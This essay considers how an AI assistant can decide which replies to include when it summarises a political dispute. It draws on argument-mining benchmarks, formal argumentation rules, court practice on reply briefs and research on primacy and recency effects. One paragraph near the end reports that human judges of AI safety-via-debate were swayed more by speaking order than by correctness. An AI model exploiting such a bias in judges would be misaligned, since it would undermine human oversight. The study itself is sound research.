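Models do best when they only have to say how two statements are related. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) used 481 pairs of statements from European Parliament debates. Asked whether one statement attacked the other, supported it or did neither, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the experts' final label 74% of the time. The experts agreed with each other on only 76.6% of the labels, so some of the model's errors are probably cases on which reasonable people differ. A small Llama model that other researchers had trained for this task scored 21%, worse than random guessing.

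In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) gave models the easier task of judging whether a text was for or against a known position. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 91.9% on texts from debate websites, where every text took a side, and 78.0% on a collection in which many texts took neither side. The human labels weren't perfect either. One annotator rechecked 442 cases in which GPT-5.2 had disagreed with the labels on texts about abortion, and agreed with the model in about a fifth of them.

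Scores fall when a model also has to find which statements are connected. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, tested this on student essays with Google's Gemini 2.5 models. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. Their best system scored 0.585 overall and 0.427 on attacks. The essays had only 42 attacks among 2,407 pairs, so a few different answers would have changed the attack score a lot. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) cites a better result, 0.747, which Cabessa, Hernault and Mushtaq got from Llama 3 on abstracts of medical trials. Those abstracts are short and follow a standard layout, which probably makes the links easier to find.

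Starting from raw text is harder still. The system that Pirozelli and colleagues built with OpenAI models works roughly as a human mapper would. It finds the statements, merges repetitions, rewrites each statement so that it makes sense alone, picks out the main conclusion and works outwards from there. On 42 short arguments from a textbook, it found the main conclusion 92.5% of the time. On student essays, its F1 for links was close to zero, largely because a match counted only when the system marked exactly the same words as the human annotator. When the system was given the statements, its F1 for links rose to 0.23. An assistant with a good log of turns has a similar advantage, because the log already separates the statements.

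These results reveal little about undercutting. Most of the tests use a single label for attacks, and *AKReF* notes that nobody could identify undercutting from existing datasets. Two judges gave Pirozelli's system 2.9 out of 3 for handling undercutting, but only eight of the arguments contained any. In the shutdown dispute, T3, T4 and T5 all depend on undercutting.

### Comparing models with a formal method

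*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could follow a debate's structure well enough to rank its arguments. It compared the models' rankings with those of QuAD (Quantitative Argumentation Debate), a formal method that scores each argument based on the arguments linked to it. Every argument in the study started at 0.5. Supporting arguments raise a score and attacks lower it, and strong attackers count for more than weak ones.

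The data were 19 debates from DebatePedia, an online collection of arguments for and against various proposals, and the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. They contained 325 arguments and 303 links. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B received the arguments as a numbered list, without the links, and ranked them by strength.

With a plain request, the models' average agreement with QuAD's order was 0.11 on both sets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Adding three worked examples, each with reasoning about the links, raised this to 0.46 on DebatePedia and 0.35 on the play. The examples also helped the models reconstruct the links, with an F1 of 0.71 on DebatePedia and 0.56 on the play. Long debates were harder, and agreement with the examples was 0.43 for the act with 11 arguments but 0.33 for the act with 39.

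The length of an argument mattered mainly with the plain request, where agreement on DebatePedia was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of arguments, 0.11 for the second-longest quarter and 0.24 for the longest. With worked examples, it was between 0.63 and 0.69 for every length.

Worked examples did less to reduce the differences between arguments at different positions in a debate. With the plain request, agreement ranged from −0.04 for arguments in the third quarter of a debate to 0.31 for those in the second. With examples, it was 0.72 in the second quarter but 0.41 in the first. Lower agreement on early arguments could be a problem in a political dispute, where the opening statements include the original accusation. But DebatePedia debates average 13 arguments, so each quarter has only about three, and some of these differences may be due to chance.

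QuAD takes no account of whether an argument is true, so high agreement with it would not make a model a good judge of a political dispute. For example, Trump's $1.5 trillion figure would have kept its starting score of 0.5 until someone answered it. The models in this study date from 2024, and the newest in any of the mapping studies is GPT-5.2, so today's leading models probably do better.

### Checking a model's map

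Pietroń and colleagues examined the errors of their three best models, and several would be easy to make in the shutdown dispute. Sentences with words such as "but" or "although" caused the most errors, about 6,900. The models often classified the speaker's position from the part before the "but". Johnson followed his September 28 concession about existing law with a "But", and a model that used only the concession would record him as agreeing with Jeffries. A checker can search the log for these words and read what follows them.

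Models also misidentify what "it", "this" and "that" refer to. Vance ended his answer about parolees by saying that Democrats wanted to "turn it back on". If the checker replaces "it" with "health care funding for parolees" and the link no longer makes sense, the link is wrong.

The most common error was to treat a neutral statement as an argument. For example, the estimate that 1.4 million lawfully present immigrants would lose coverage could serve either party. For each link, the checker should be able to name the statement it makes more or less likely, and delete the link if there isn't one. About 2,000 errors came from the reverse, treating evidence as mere information. KFF's explanation of who the limits affect is a reply to Johnson, even though it doesn't criticize him. Checkers should therefore also look at the statements the model left unconnected.

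Some errors favour one side. On the death penalty, 43% of the three models' errors were neutral statements labelled as opposition. A checker can detect this by counting the corrections to each party's statements separately.

Checking who made each statement can reveal other mistakes. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) reports that about 18% of the attacks a prompted model found were between two statements by the same person. Using the model's probabilities for each label cut this to 7%. People sometimes contradict themselves, so these links need checking before anyone deletes them.

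Models can also invent a connection that sounds plausible. Baba and Chudziak addressed this by instructing the final decision-making model to answer "none" unless the text supported a link. A checker can apply the same rule by asking for the words that connect the two statements. Pirozelli and colleagues found that their maps varied considerably between runs, so a checker with little time could map the dispute twice and start with the links that differ.

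## Deciding how many replies to include

Even after repeated replies are merged, a map may contain more replies than fit in a short answer. To leave some out safely, an assistant needs to know how much each reply strengthens or weakens the original claim. AI researchers have written formal rules for calculating this, but two of the best known give very different results when someone leaves out the later replies in a dispute.

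### Arguments that stand or fall

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, treats a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which others, ignoring their content. An argument is accepted if every argument that attacks it is itself attacked by an accepted argument. The procedure starts by accepting every argument that has no attackers and rejecting the arguments those attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Dung calls the resulting set of accepted arguments the grounded extension.

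Suppose each turn in a chain fully defeats the one before it. T2 defeats T1, T3 restores T1 by defeating T2, and the pattern continues, so T1 stands after one, three or five turns and falls after two or four. A summary limited to two replies would leave the Republican charge standing, and a limit of three would reverse that. Under a last-rebuttal policy, the result would flip whenever either side replied.

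Dung wanted the theory to explain an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". The paper opens with an imaginary quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says negotiation is impossible because the other government won't recognise his own. The second points out that the refusal is mutual. The first then calls the second speaker's government terrorist, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the quarrel stops there, the first speaker wins, even though nobody has checked whether the accusation is true.

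The rule also can't record a reply that only partly succeeds, such as Vance's answer to KFF, which covers parolees but not refugees or trafficking survivors. An assistant can avoid this problem by splitting T4 into a separate statement for each group.

T4 and T5 could also be drawn as attacking each other, because they rest on rival definitions of an illegal immigrant. Dung discusses a similar case called the Nixon diamond. Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests he was not a pacifist, and a Quaker, which suggests he was. Each argument attacks the other, so a sceptical reasoner accepts neither. If T4 and T5 attack each other, every turn in the shutdown chain is under attack, and the grounded extension is empty. Under a less cautious version of Dung's theory, there are two positions that can defend themselves, T1 with T3 and T5, and T2 with T4. This describes the parole question better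 than a win for either side would. Adding one arrow to the map changed the result without adding a turn, so how the assistant draws the links can matter as much as how many replies it includes.

### Scores instead of wins

Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter proposed a graded rule in 2001, which they called a categoriser. *A Comparative Study of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2016) gives the formula. An argument that nobody attacks scores 1. Any other argument scores 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of its attackers' scores.

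In a chain of two turns, T2 scores 1, so T1 scores 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. Adding T3, which scores 1, lowers T2 to 0.5 and raises T1 to 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.667.

| Turns so far | T1 under Dung's rule | T1 under the graded rule | Change made by the newest turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Stands | 1.000 | |
| 2 | Falls | 0.500 | −0.500 |
| 3 | Stands | 0.667 | +0.167 |
| 4 | Falls | 0.600 | −0.067 |
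| 5 | Stands | 0.625 | +0.025 |
| 6 | Falls | 0.615 | −0.010 |

The scores settle near 0.618, the positive number that satisfies x = 1/(1 + x). From the third turn on, each reply moves T1's score at most two fifths as much as the previous reply did. If this rule is right, a summary that stops at T4 loses very little.

The rules give different results because they rest on opposite assumptions about how decisive replies are. Under Dung's rule, one successful reply defeats its target, and a successful answer to that reply restores the target completely. Under Besnard and Hunter's rule, a single reply can at most halve its target's score, and a claim that has received an objection never returns to 1.

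Dung's assumption works well for claims that can be checked against a record. The text of the July law refutes Vance's remark that it "turned off" federal money for emergency care, but the graded rule would still give the remark a score of 0.5. The graded rule works better for questions on which people find replies more or less persuasive, such as whether an administration used parole too freely. The shutdown dispute contains both kinds of question, so neither rule fits all of it.

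Under the graded rule, a claim loses strength even to objections that fail. A claim with one unanswered objection scores 0.5. A claim with two objections also scores 0.5 if each objection has an unanswered reply. Three such objections lower the score to 0.4. This matters in politics because a party could weaken any claim by raising enough bad objections to it.

The example in *A Comparative Study of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* has the same problem. It has five arguments, a to e, and e attacks d. Under Dung's rule e stands and d falls, but the categoriser gives d 0.65 and e only 0.53. *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2025) criticises the categoriser for such mismatches. It also criticises it because a single ranking can't represent two rival positions that are both defensible, as in the Nixon diamond.

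Other graded rules treat the number of attackers differently. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) compares the categoriser with one rule that favours the number of attackers over their quality and another that favours quality over number. A summary needs something closer to the rule that favours quality, because if only the strongest attacker counts, ten press releases repeating the same denial weaken a claim no more than one does.

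### Several objections to one claim

Leaving out a branch can mislead a reader more than leaving out a late turn. For example, the argument in T5 that the people affected by the July law should count as illegal immigrants drew two objections, one from PolitiFact and KFF Health News about the limits on parolees' access to Medicaid and one from Julia Gelatt about refugees and trafficking victims. Suppose a Republican answers the first by pointing out that parolees could get insurance subsidies, and nobody answers Gelatt.

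Under Dung's rule, the new reply defeats the Medicaid objection, but Gelatt's objection is unanswered and so defeats the argument in T5. Under the graded rule, the new reply scores 1, the Medicaid objection 0.5 and Gelatt's objection 1. The argument in T5 scores 1/(1 + 0.5 + 1), or 0.40.

The last-rebuttal policy would produce a summary that follows only the newest branch and leaves out Gelatt. Without Gelatt, the argument in T5 would stand under Dung's rule and score 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, under the other rule. Both ratings would be too high.

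In the previous section's map of the shutdown dispute, including T5 determines whether T1 stands under Dung's rule but barely changes T1's score under the graded rule. Neither rule accounts for supporting arguments, so the calculation omits the White House's points about emergency care and California. That leaves T1 opposed by Jeffries' two statements, one about existing law and one about the Democrats' proposals. With T5 included, T1 stands under Dung's rule and scores 0.476 under the graded rule. Without T5, T1 falls under Dung's rule and scores 0.462 under the graded rule.

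An assistant shouldn't show readers any of these numbers, because 0.476 is not the probability that the Republicans were right. The calculations are more useful for checking a draft. The assistant can remove a reply, apply both rules again, and reconsider the cut if a claim no longer stands or a score changes a lot.

### How big a whole tree gets

A whole-tree policy avoids these problems, but trees grow quickly. If every statement draws three replies and the tree goes to depth 4, it contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 statements, two thirds of them at depth 4. At 25 words each, that is about 3,000 words, which would take most people more than ten minutes to read. Stopping at depth 2 would reduce the tree to 13 statements and about 325 words, while continuing to depth 5 would increase it to 364 statements and about 9,100 words.

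Removing the bottom layer of 81 statements from this 121-statement tree lowers the original claim's score under the graded rule from 0.475 to 0.368. The same cut in a single chain changes the score by only 0.025. Later replies matter less as a tree gets deeper, but their effect fades much more slowly when each statement draws several replies.

Real disputes are usually smaller than this once someone has merged the repetitions. The map of the shutdown dispute has ten statements, which would take about 250 words at the same rate, without any evidence. Even formal theorists merge arguments. *Logical Argumentation* (Besnard and Hunter, 2008) uses trees to collate arguments and counterarguments exhaustively, but a tree needs to take into account only the undercuts it identifies as "canonical".

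### How institutions end an exchange

Courts have to hear both sides, but they also limit the number of replies. In a US federal appeal, the appealing party files a brief, the other party answers it, and the first party may reply. The rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal law, bars further briefs without the court's permission. For civil cases in England and Wales, *No statement of case after a reply to be filed* (2022) likewise requires the court's permission for any statement of case after a reply.

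An appeal court that uses a fixed-depth policy with a limit of two replies gives the last word to the side that spoke first. The court can defend that order because the first side is asking it to overturn a decision. An assistant that copied the limit would always give the accuser the last word. Scientific journals often give it to the criticised authors instead, by printing their reply beside the critical comment and ending the exchange there.

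Courts also control what a reply may contain. Nevada's appellate rules (Nevada Legislature, 2024) limit a reply brief to "answering any new matter" in the opposing brief. They allow ten pages for a typed motion but only five for a reply supporting it. The Department of Justice (2002) quotes a federal appeals court that refused to consider new theories in a reply brief because the other side would have no opportunity to address them.

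If a reply raises something new, the other side can ask to file a further brief, called a sur-reply. The Department of Justice (2024) quotes a federal court in the District of Columbia as saying that the matter "must be truly new." In *The Courtland Company, Inc. v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2022), the US District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia refused a sur-reply because the reply only reasserted earlier points. A Department of Justice brief (2014) quotes one court's worry that briefing could otherwise become "an endless pursuit".

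A judge can also refuse the sur-reply and ignore the new material, as the judge did in *International-Matex Tank Terminals-Illinois v. Chemical Bank*, which is on Justia, a website that publishes court documents. But a judge who refuses the sur-reply must not then rely on the new material. An order from New Mexico, also on Justia, quotes an appeals court's ruling that doing so is an abuse of discretion.

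That ruling also works well for summaries. An assistant may report the parole argument together with the reply about refugees, or it may leave both out of a very short answer. It should not report the parole argument and let it shape the conclusion while omitting the reply.

A new point doesn't reopen the whole case, either. In another order on Justia, a judge let the government answer allegations that a man named Malik first made in his reply, but declined to consider the other issues in the government's draft.

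Under Nevada's rules, a party that finds an important legal authority after filing its brief can notify the court, but only "without argument". An assistant could treat a late correction the same way, updating the fact without giving the speaker another turn. Under *Rule 38.3. Reply Brief* (2026), a Texas appeals court can decide a case before the reply brief arrives. Similarly, an assistant answering a question on October 1 doesn't have to wait for KFF's explanation the next day, as long as it dates the answer.

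French press law, in Legifrance's *Loi du 29 juillet 1881 sur la liberté de la presse* (2018), lets anyone whom a daily newspaper names or identifies require it to print a reply within three days, free of charge. During election campaigns, the deadline is 24 hours. The reply must appear in the same place and type as the original article. It can be as long as the article, or up to 50 lines if the article was shorter than that, but no longer than 200 lines.

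If the journalist adds new comments when printing the person's reply, the person can reply again. This comes close to a new-matter rule, except that the newspaper's new comments reopen the exchange. The law also limits repetition. When an article attacks a group for its ethnicity, nationality, race or religion, certain associations can reply on the group's behalf, but once the paper has printed one association's reply, the others can't demand space for theirs.

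Wikipedia's editors disagree about whether to include replies that contain no argument. One essay on the site is named after Mandy Rice-Davies, a figure in Britain's Profumo scandal. Told in 1963 that Lord Astor denied having an affair with her, she answered, "well he would, wouldn't he?" The essay argues that an article needn't include a bare denial, because an accused person can be expected to make one. Another essay, "Mandy Rice-Davies does not apply", replies that a denial takes only a few words and that readers who don't see one may assume the person never made it. It adds that editors can fix the balance by writing more about the evidence and less about the denial. This is consistent with site policy, which tells editors to report a living person's denial of any allegation they include.

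### The new-matter rule

These practices point towards the new-matter rule, under which an assistant includes a reply in a summary only if it brings evidence or an argument that nobody had already answered when the speaker replied. A new argument therefore stays in the summary even if someone answers it later. The rule doesn't depend on how deep in the chain a reply comes or on who spoke last.

A point is "answered" once someone has responded to it, whether or not the response was any good. If "answered" meant "refuted", the assistant would have to decide who was right before deciding what to report. It should save that judgement for the verdict, if it gives one.

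The institutional examples suggest some additions:

- If a reply mixes old and new points, only the new ones go in.
- After including a new argument, the assistant looks for the answer to it and includes that too.
- If the accused person has only denied the charge, the denial gets a clause.
- Each branch of the map ends where the later turns stop adding anything.

Under the rule, a summary of the shutdown dispute would include all of T1 to T5. It would give Jeffries' phrase "an outright lie" only a clause, but his point about federal law is an argument.

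| Statement | What it adds | What the summary does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T2, Jeffries | Existing law bars the coverage | Includes it |
| T3, Johnson and the White House | Section 2141, its cost, emergency care and California | Includes it |
| T4, KFF | Whom the limits affect and what the emergency money pays for | Includes it |
| T5, Vance and Johnson | Many people got their status improperly | Includes it |
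| Gelatt on refugees and trafficking victims | T5 doesn't cover everyone affected | Includes it with T5 |
| Whitehouse, October 3 | Nothing; he repeats T2 | Leaves it out |
| Johnson, October 14 | Nothing; he repeats T3 | Leaves it out |
| Trump, October 19 | A figure with no calculation behind it | Corrects it if the user has heard it |
| Bis, October 2026 | Immigrants should support themselves | Includes it in answers about the policy's purpose |

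The summary therefore goes one reply past T5. A fixed limit of four replies would have stopped just before Gelatt's point. A last-rebuttal policy applied on October 14 would have gone back to the page 57 argument, which analysts had answered almost two weeks earlier.

The rule applies to each branch of the argument separately. The Democrats' account of their motive doesn't answer anything in T2 to T5, but it answers the other half of T1, so it belongs in any summary that repeats the charge about motive. The White House's point about California is also included, together with the reply about the state's limits on enrolment.

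Those additions could crowd a short answer. When there isn't room for every new point, the assistant should start with the ones that bear most directly on the user's question. Someone who wants to know whether the bill would have put people with no legal status on Medicaid needs section 2141 and KFF's explanation of it, but may not need the California argument.

### Who decides what is new

One worry is that the rule gives the assistant editorial power. The assistant has to decide whether Johnson's latest version of an argument is a repetition, and his supporters may see an important difference that it misses. Courts have the same difficulty, even with lawyers on both sides. In a lawsuit over the National Security Agency's bulk collection of data, the plaintiffs asked to file sur-replies, partly because they said the government had misrepresented the law. The Department of Justice's *Government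 Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motions for Leave to File Surreplies* argued that the issue was old and accused the plaintiffs of trying "to have the last word". It also quoted an earlier ruling that an alleged mischaracterisation is not new matter.

An assistant should probably be less strict than that about misquotation. A judge can compare both sides' papers, but most people who read a chatbot's summary will not open the sources. If Johnson misdescribes what Jeffries said, the assistant should check the transcript and correct the description itself, so that readers aren't misled and the summary doesn't need to include another reply.

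The other policies still leave someone with editorial power. Whoever sets a fixed depth also chooses which side ends the account, even in disputes they know nothing about. A last-rebuttal policy gives that choice to whichever politician spoke most recently. A whole-tree policy comes closest to neutrality, but someone still has to merge the repetitions and decide where each reply belongs.

The new-matter rule involves more judgement in each case, so the assistant should leave a record that an outsider can check. For each reply it includes, it can log the new evidence or argument in one sentence. For each reply it leaves out, it can log the earlier statement that the reply repeats. If nobody can write the entry for a reply, the decision about that reply was probably wrong.

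Counting the omissions by party is another useful check. In the shutdown dispute, the assistant would leave out Johnson's repetitions on October 3 and October 14. It would also leave out Whitehouse's on October 3 and Senator Murray's remark about Republicans' "outright lies". An uneven count would give a reviewer reason to read the omitted statements, though it wouldn't prove bias, because one party may repeat itself more.

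Speakers could also learn to exploit the rule by adding a new detail every day. Courts refuse sur-replies that merely amplify an earlier point, and an assistant can do the same. A new estimate of the cost of section 2141 would update T3 without giving its author the last word in the summary. An estimate showing that the money would go to different people would be new matter, because it would bear on T4.

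### When the rule could silence a side

A side that adds nothing new may still deserve to appear. If Jeffries had only called the charge a lie, a strict version of the rule would have omitted him, and the summary would have gone straight from the accusation to section 2141. The clause for bare denials prevents that, but it should cover only the first denial. Otherwise, Whitehouse and every other senator who repeated it would get a clause too.

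An assistant can't easily include a side's best argument if it hasn't found the person who made it, such as Senator Gallego on emergency care. Under the new-matter rule, an assistant that stopped at Jeffries' weaker answer would record the point as answered and might never look for the stronger reply. It should therefore keep a later reply that answers the same point in a different way.

The rule also favours people with the staff to produce new material. A day after the shutdown began, the White House was able to publish a memo with costs for each provision. The refugees and trafficking survivors who stood to lose Medicaid had no equivalent, and none of the speakers in T1 to T5 belonged to either group. French law deals with a similar problem by letting associations reply on behalf of people whom a newspaper has attacked as a group. An assistant can't grant a right of reply, but it can search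 for statements from refugee organisations before it decides that a branch has ended.

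## What the last word does to readers

The new-matter rule determines which replies go into a summary but not their order. If the last reply gains influence from its position, two summaries of the shutdown dispute could contain exactly the same sentences and still favour different parties. Psychologists call this advantage a recency effect, and the same advantage for the first message a primacy effect. Experimenters have found both many times since the 1920s. Which one appears depends largely on how much time passes between the messages and on whether people form an opinion along the way.

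### A law of primacy that did not hold

In 1925 the American psychologist Frederick Lund gave students written arguments for and against several propositions. Some read the case in favour first and others the case against. Their final opinions leaned towards whichever side they had read first, and Lund called this the law of primacy in persuasion. When Carl Hovland and Wallace Mandell repeated the study in the 1950s, they found recency, an advantage for the side read last, more often than primacy.

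Norman Miller and Donald Campbell suggested in 1959 that both results could be right, because people forget. They edited the transcript of a lawsuit for damages into one block with the plaintiff's case and another with the defendant's. Some people took in both blocks in one session, and others took them in a week apart. Some gave their judgement straight after the second block, and others a week later.

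| Gap between the two sides | Gap before the judgement | Side with the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | Neither |
| None | One week | First |
| One week | None | Last |
| One week | One week | Neither |

Memory fades quickly at first and then levels off. If people hear the second block a week after the first and judge right away, they remember the second far better. If they judge a week later instead, the second block has faded too and lost most of its advantage. If they hear both blocks together and judge a week later, the two have faded about equally, which leaves a small advantage for whichever they heard first.

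A summary puts T1 to T5 on one screen, so most of its readers belong in the top two rows. The third row better fits someone who heard Vance on September 28 and saw nothing more about the dispute until KFF published its explanation on October 2.

### Judging along the way or at the end

In *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992) added a second condition, which is whether people revise their opinion after every message (step-by-step judgement) or decide only after they have received all of them (end-of-sequence judgement).

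In the step-by-step case, the effect of a message depends on how much room the opinion has to move. A strong belief has further to fall, so an objection costs it more. In a simplified version of their model, B is the strength of a belief, from 0 to 1, and s is the strength of a message:

- A supporting message changes B to B + s(1 − B).
- An opposing message changes B to B − sB.

Suppose a reader starts with a belief of 0.5 and reads one message on each side, both with a strength of 0.4. If the supporting message comes first, belief rises to 0.70 and then falls to 0.42. In the reverse order, it falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.58. Either way, the reader ends up leaning toward the side of the last message.

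We can apply the same formulas to someone reading through the shutdown dispute. T1, T3 and T5 count as supporting the Republican charge, and T2 and T4 as opposing it. Each has a strength of 0.4, chosen only for illustration. The right-hand column repeats T1's score under Besnard and Hunter's graded rule.

| After | Step-by-step reader's belief in T1 | T1's score under the graded rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
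| T1 | 0.70 | 1.000 |
| T2 | 0.42 | 0.500 |
| T3 | 0.65 | 0.667 |
| T4 | 0.39 | 0.600 |
| T5 | 0.63 | 0.625 |

T5 hardly changes the score, but it moves this reader by 0.24, and a sixth or tenth turn would move them about as much. An assistant that used only the graded rule to decide where to stop could therefore cut a reply that makes little logical difference but would have changed a reader's mind.

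End-of-sequence readers combine the messages before they adjust their opinion. Two equally strong messages on opposite sides cancel, and the reader stays at 0.5. A reader with no initial opinion may take one from the first message, which produces primacy. Hogarth and Einhorn also expected people to revert to judging step by step when the material was too long or complicated to hold in mind. If that is right, a whole-tree summary of several thousand words is more likely to produce a recency effect than a short paragraph.

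Experiments published in 2026 show how small a change can create an order effect. Researchers recruited 1,124 people who believed in homeopathy. All but the comparison groups read two texts, one describing individual studies in which homeopathy seemed to work and the other explaining that the evidence as a whole shows it works no better than a placebo. In the first two experiments, after each text, people rated how trustworthy they found research on homeopathy. Those who read the scientific consensus last were more likely to say afterward that homeopathy doesn't work, by 16 percentage points in one experiment and 15 in the other.

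The third experiment compared the two orders with and without the ratings. Putting the consensus last raised disbelief by 18 points when the ratings were included, but made no detectable difference when they were left out. The researchers hadn't planned to compare those two results, but the gap between them was larger than chance would easily explain.

They offered two reasons why the ratings might matter. A question between the texts makes people stop and judge step by step. It also makes them commit themselves, and someone who has called the research trustworthy can't comfortably dismiss it a minute later. Hovland and colleagues had worried in 1957 about the opposite result, that people who commit themselves after hearing one side will stick with it. Both could be true, because the homeopathy supporters had committed themselves to trusting the research and had said nothing between the texts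 about whether homeopathy works.

Chatbot users often ask follow-up questions. A user might ask whether Johnson is right about page 57, read the reply, and then ask, "so the Democrats were lying?" That user has taken a position after T3, before reading T4. They might have formed a different opinion if they had read all five turns in a single answer. This is only a reasonable guess, because the homeopathy experiments used fixed texts.

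### Opposing messages days apart

Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2010), in *Dynamic Public Opinion*, tested both conditions on a political question. Their first experiment asked 1,302 participants about the Patriot Act, which widened the US government's surveillance powers after the September 11, 2001 attacks. One message defended the law as a way to catch terrorists, and the other attacked it as a threat to civil liberties. Participants then rated their support for the law on a seven-point scale.

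When people saw both messages together, their average support was about the same as in a control group that saw neither. For other participants, who saw the messages about ten days apart, the result depended on what the researchers had asked them to do while reading.

One group rated how "dynamic" each statement was, for example in its use of action verbs, which kept their attention on the wording. In this group, the last message had more influence. Support averaged 3.94 when the civil liberties message came last and 4.84 when the terrorism message did, a difference of 0.90 points from order alone. The control group averaged 4.38.

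Another group rated how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the law. They had formed an opinion by the end of the first session, and the first message influenced them more than the second. Among people given no special instructions, the two messages had equal influence.

The likely explanation is that people who form an opinion while reading can remember it after forgetting the arguments, while people who don't must form one later from what they still remember, which is mostly the newest message. This fits Miller and Campbell better than it fits Hogarth and Einhorn's model, which gives the last message the advantage when people judge as they go. Hogarth and Einhorn's formulas assume that people accept each message at face value, but someone who has held an opinion for ten days may argue against the next message.

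In a second experiment, on a proposal to limit urban growth, Chong and Druckman gave no reading instructions and instead used a questionnaire to identify people who habitually form opinions. When opposing messages came weeks apart, these people gave more weight to what they had read earlier, while people who seldom form opinions followed the latest message. The difference therefore doesn't depend on an artificial task about verbs.

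In *Framing politics*, Lecheler (2010) reports a Dutch experiment with 1,324 participants that varied the delay between two opposing news articles. People first read an article about Bulgaria and Romania, which had recently joined the European Union. The article emphasised either the economic opportunities or the risks. Some read the opposite version 15 minutes, a day, a week or two weeks later. The table gives their average view of the economic benefits on a seven-point scale after each article.

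| Delay | Opportunities first, risks last | Risks first, opportunities last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 4.10, then 3.86 | 2.71, then 3.33 |
| One day | 4.14, then 3.81 | 3.32, then 3.92 |
| One week | 4.45, then 3.97 | 3.39, then 4.03 |
| Two weeks | 4.46, then 3.51 | 3.38, then 3.94 |

Lecheler concluded that the latest article had the strongest influence, because opinions moved towards it in all eight groups, and by a statistically significant amount in six. But opinions can move towards the second article without it outweighing the first. To see which had more influence, we need to compare the final numbers in each row. After 15 minutes, people who had read about the opportunities last were still less positive than people who had read about them first, at 3.33 against 3.86. After a day or a week, the order made almost no difference. The last article had more influence only after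 two weeks, when people who had read about the opportunities last were more positive, at 3.94 against 3.51.

These groups had between 21 and 41 people, so a gap of half a point could easily be due to chance, and the group at 2.71 had started unusually low. Still, Miller and Campbell would have predicted this pattern, in which a recency effect appears only after a long delay. Participants who knew more about politics were less inclined to follow the latest article.

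### The first speaker in trials and debates

Trials are a natural place to look for a last-word effect because both sides present their whole case to people who then decide. The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker argued that recency effects were pervasive in criminal trials. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, objected that earlier experiments hadn't followed courtroom procedure closely enough. In an experiment that kept the structure of a criminal trial, simulated jurors returned guilty verdicts most often when the strongest prosecution witnesses, and the strongest parts of their testimony, came first.

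*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a format closer to a chain of rebuttals. Language models debated who was guilty in a detective story. The two sides alternated for three turns each, so the side that spoke second also had the last word. The 369 human judges had to read the turns in order before choosing between two suspects. They were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second.

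The judges chose the first speaker's suspect 63% of the time when that speaker was right and 59% of the time when that speaker was wrong. Speaking first seems to have helped more than being right. But the study used only four stories. The correct side always spoke first in two and always second in the other two, so the judges may have found one pair of stories harder. Liu and colleagues also hadn't listed speaking order among the hypotheses they registered before the study. The result is a good reason to doubt that the last word usually wins, but it is weak evidence that the first speaker usually wins.

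Republicans spoke first in the shutdown dispute. A summary that runs from T1 to T5 gives them both the first and the last word, so it would favour them under either effect.

### A denial after a fact-check

Most experiments on message order give each side one message. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, tested a longer exchange during the 2016 US presidential campaign, with a claim, a fact-check, a denial and an attack on the fact-checker's source.

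The claim, from Donald Trump's speech at the Republican convention, was that crime in America was rising. Participants read a news article based on a real CNN report. The shortest version contained only Trump's claim. The next added FBI figures showing a long fall in violent crime. A third also quoted Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, questioning those figures. The longest added Manafort's argument that nobody could trust the FBI because it hadn't recommended charging Hillary Clinton over her emails. A control group read about birdwatching.

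Participants then said how crime had changed, on a scale where 5 meant the largest increase. These are the averages for Trump supporters in a sample recruited by the polling company Morning Consult:

| What the article contained | Average belief |
| --- | --- |
| Claim only | 4.17 |
| Claim and fact-check | 3.31 |
| Claim, fact-check and denial | 3.62 |
| Claim, fact-check, denial and attack on the source | 3.65 |

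The fact-check lowered the average by 0.86 points, and adding Manafort's denial raised it by 0.31, reversing 36% of the correction. Adding his attack on the FBI had almost no further effect.

The article's statistical tables don't test that third directly. They compare each version with the uncorrected article and the birdwatching article, but don't compare the fact-check alone with the fact-check and denial. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that a difference between two groups of Trump supporters in the Morning Consult sample would have to be about 0.37 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so 0.31 falls short. In a second, larger sample from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, the denial took back 0.30 points, which is close to the threshold for that sample. Nearly the same result in two separate samples makes chance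 a less likely explanation, but the exact fraction is uncertain.

Even after reading the denial and the attack, Trump supporters in both samples ended up well below those who had read only the claim, so the weak last word didn't cancel the evidence before it. Among Clinton supporters, the denial made no consistent difference.

Although the fact-check made Trump supporters' beliefs about crime more accurate, those who read it rated the article as less accurate and less fair than those who read only Trump's claim did. In the Morning Consult sample, they also rated federal crime statistics lower, at 2.7 out of 4 instead of 3.0. Readers can accept a correction and still trust its source less. This matters for an AI assistant because readers who trust it less may not believe its next correction.

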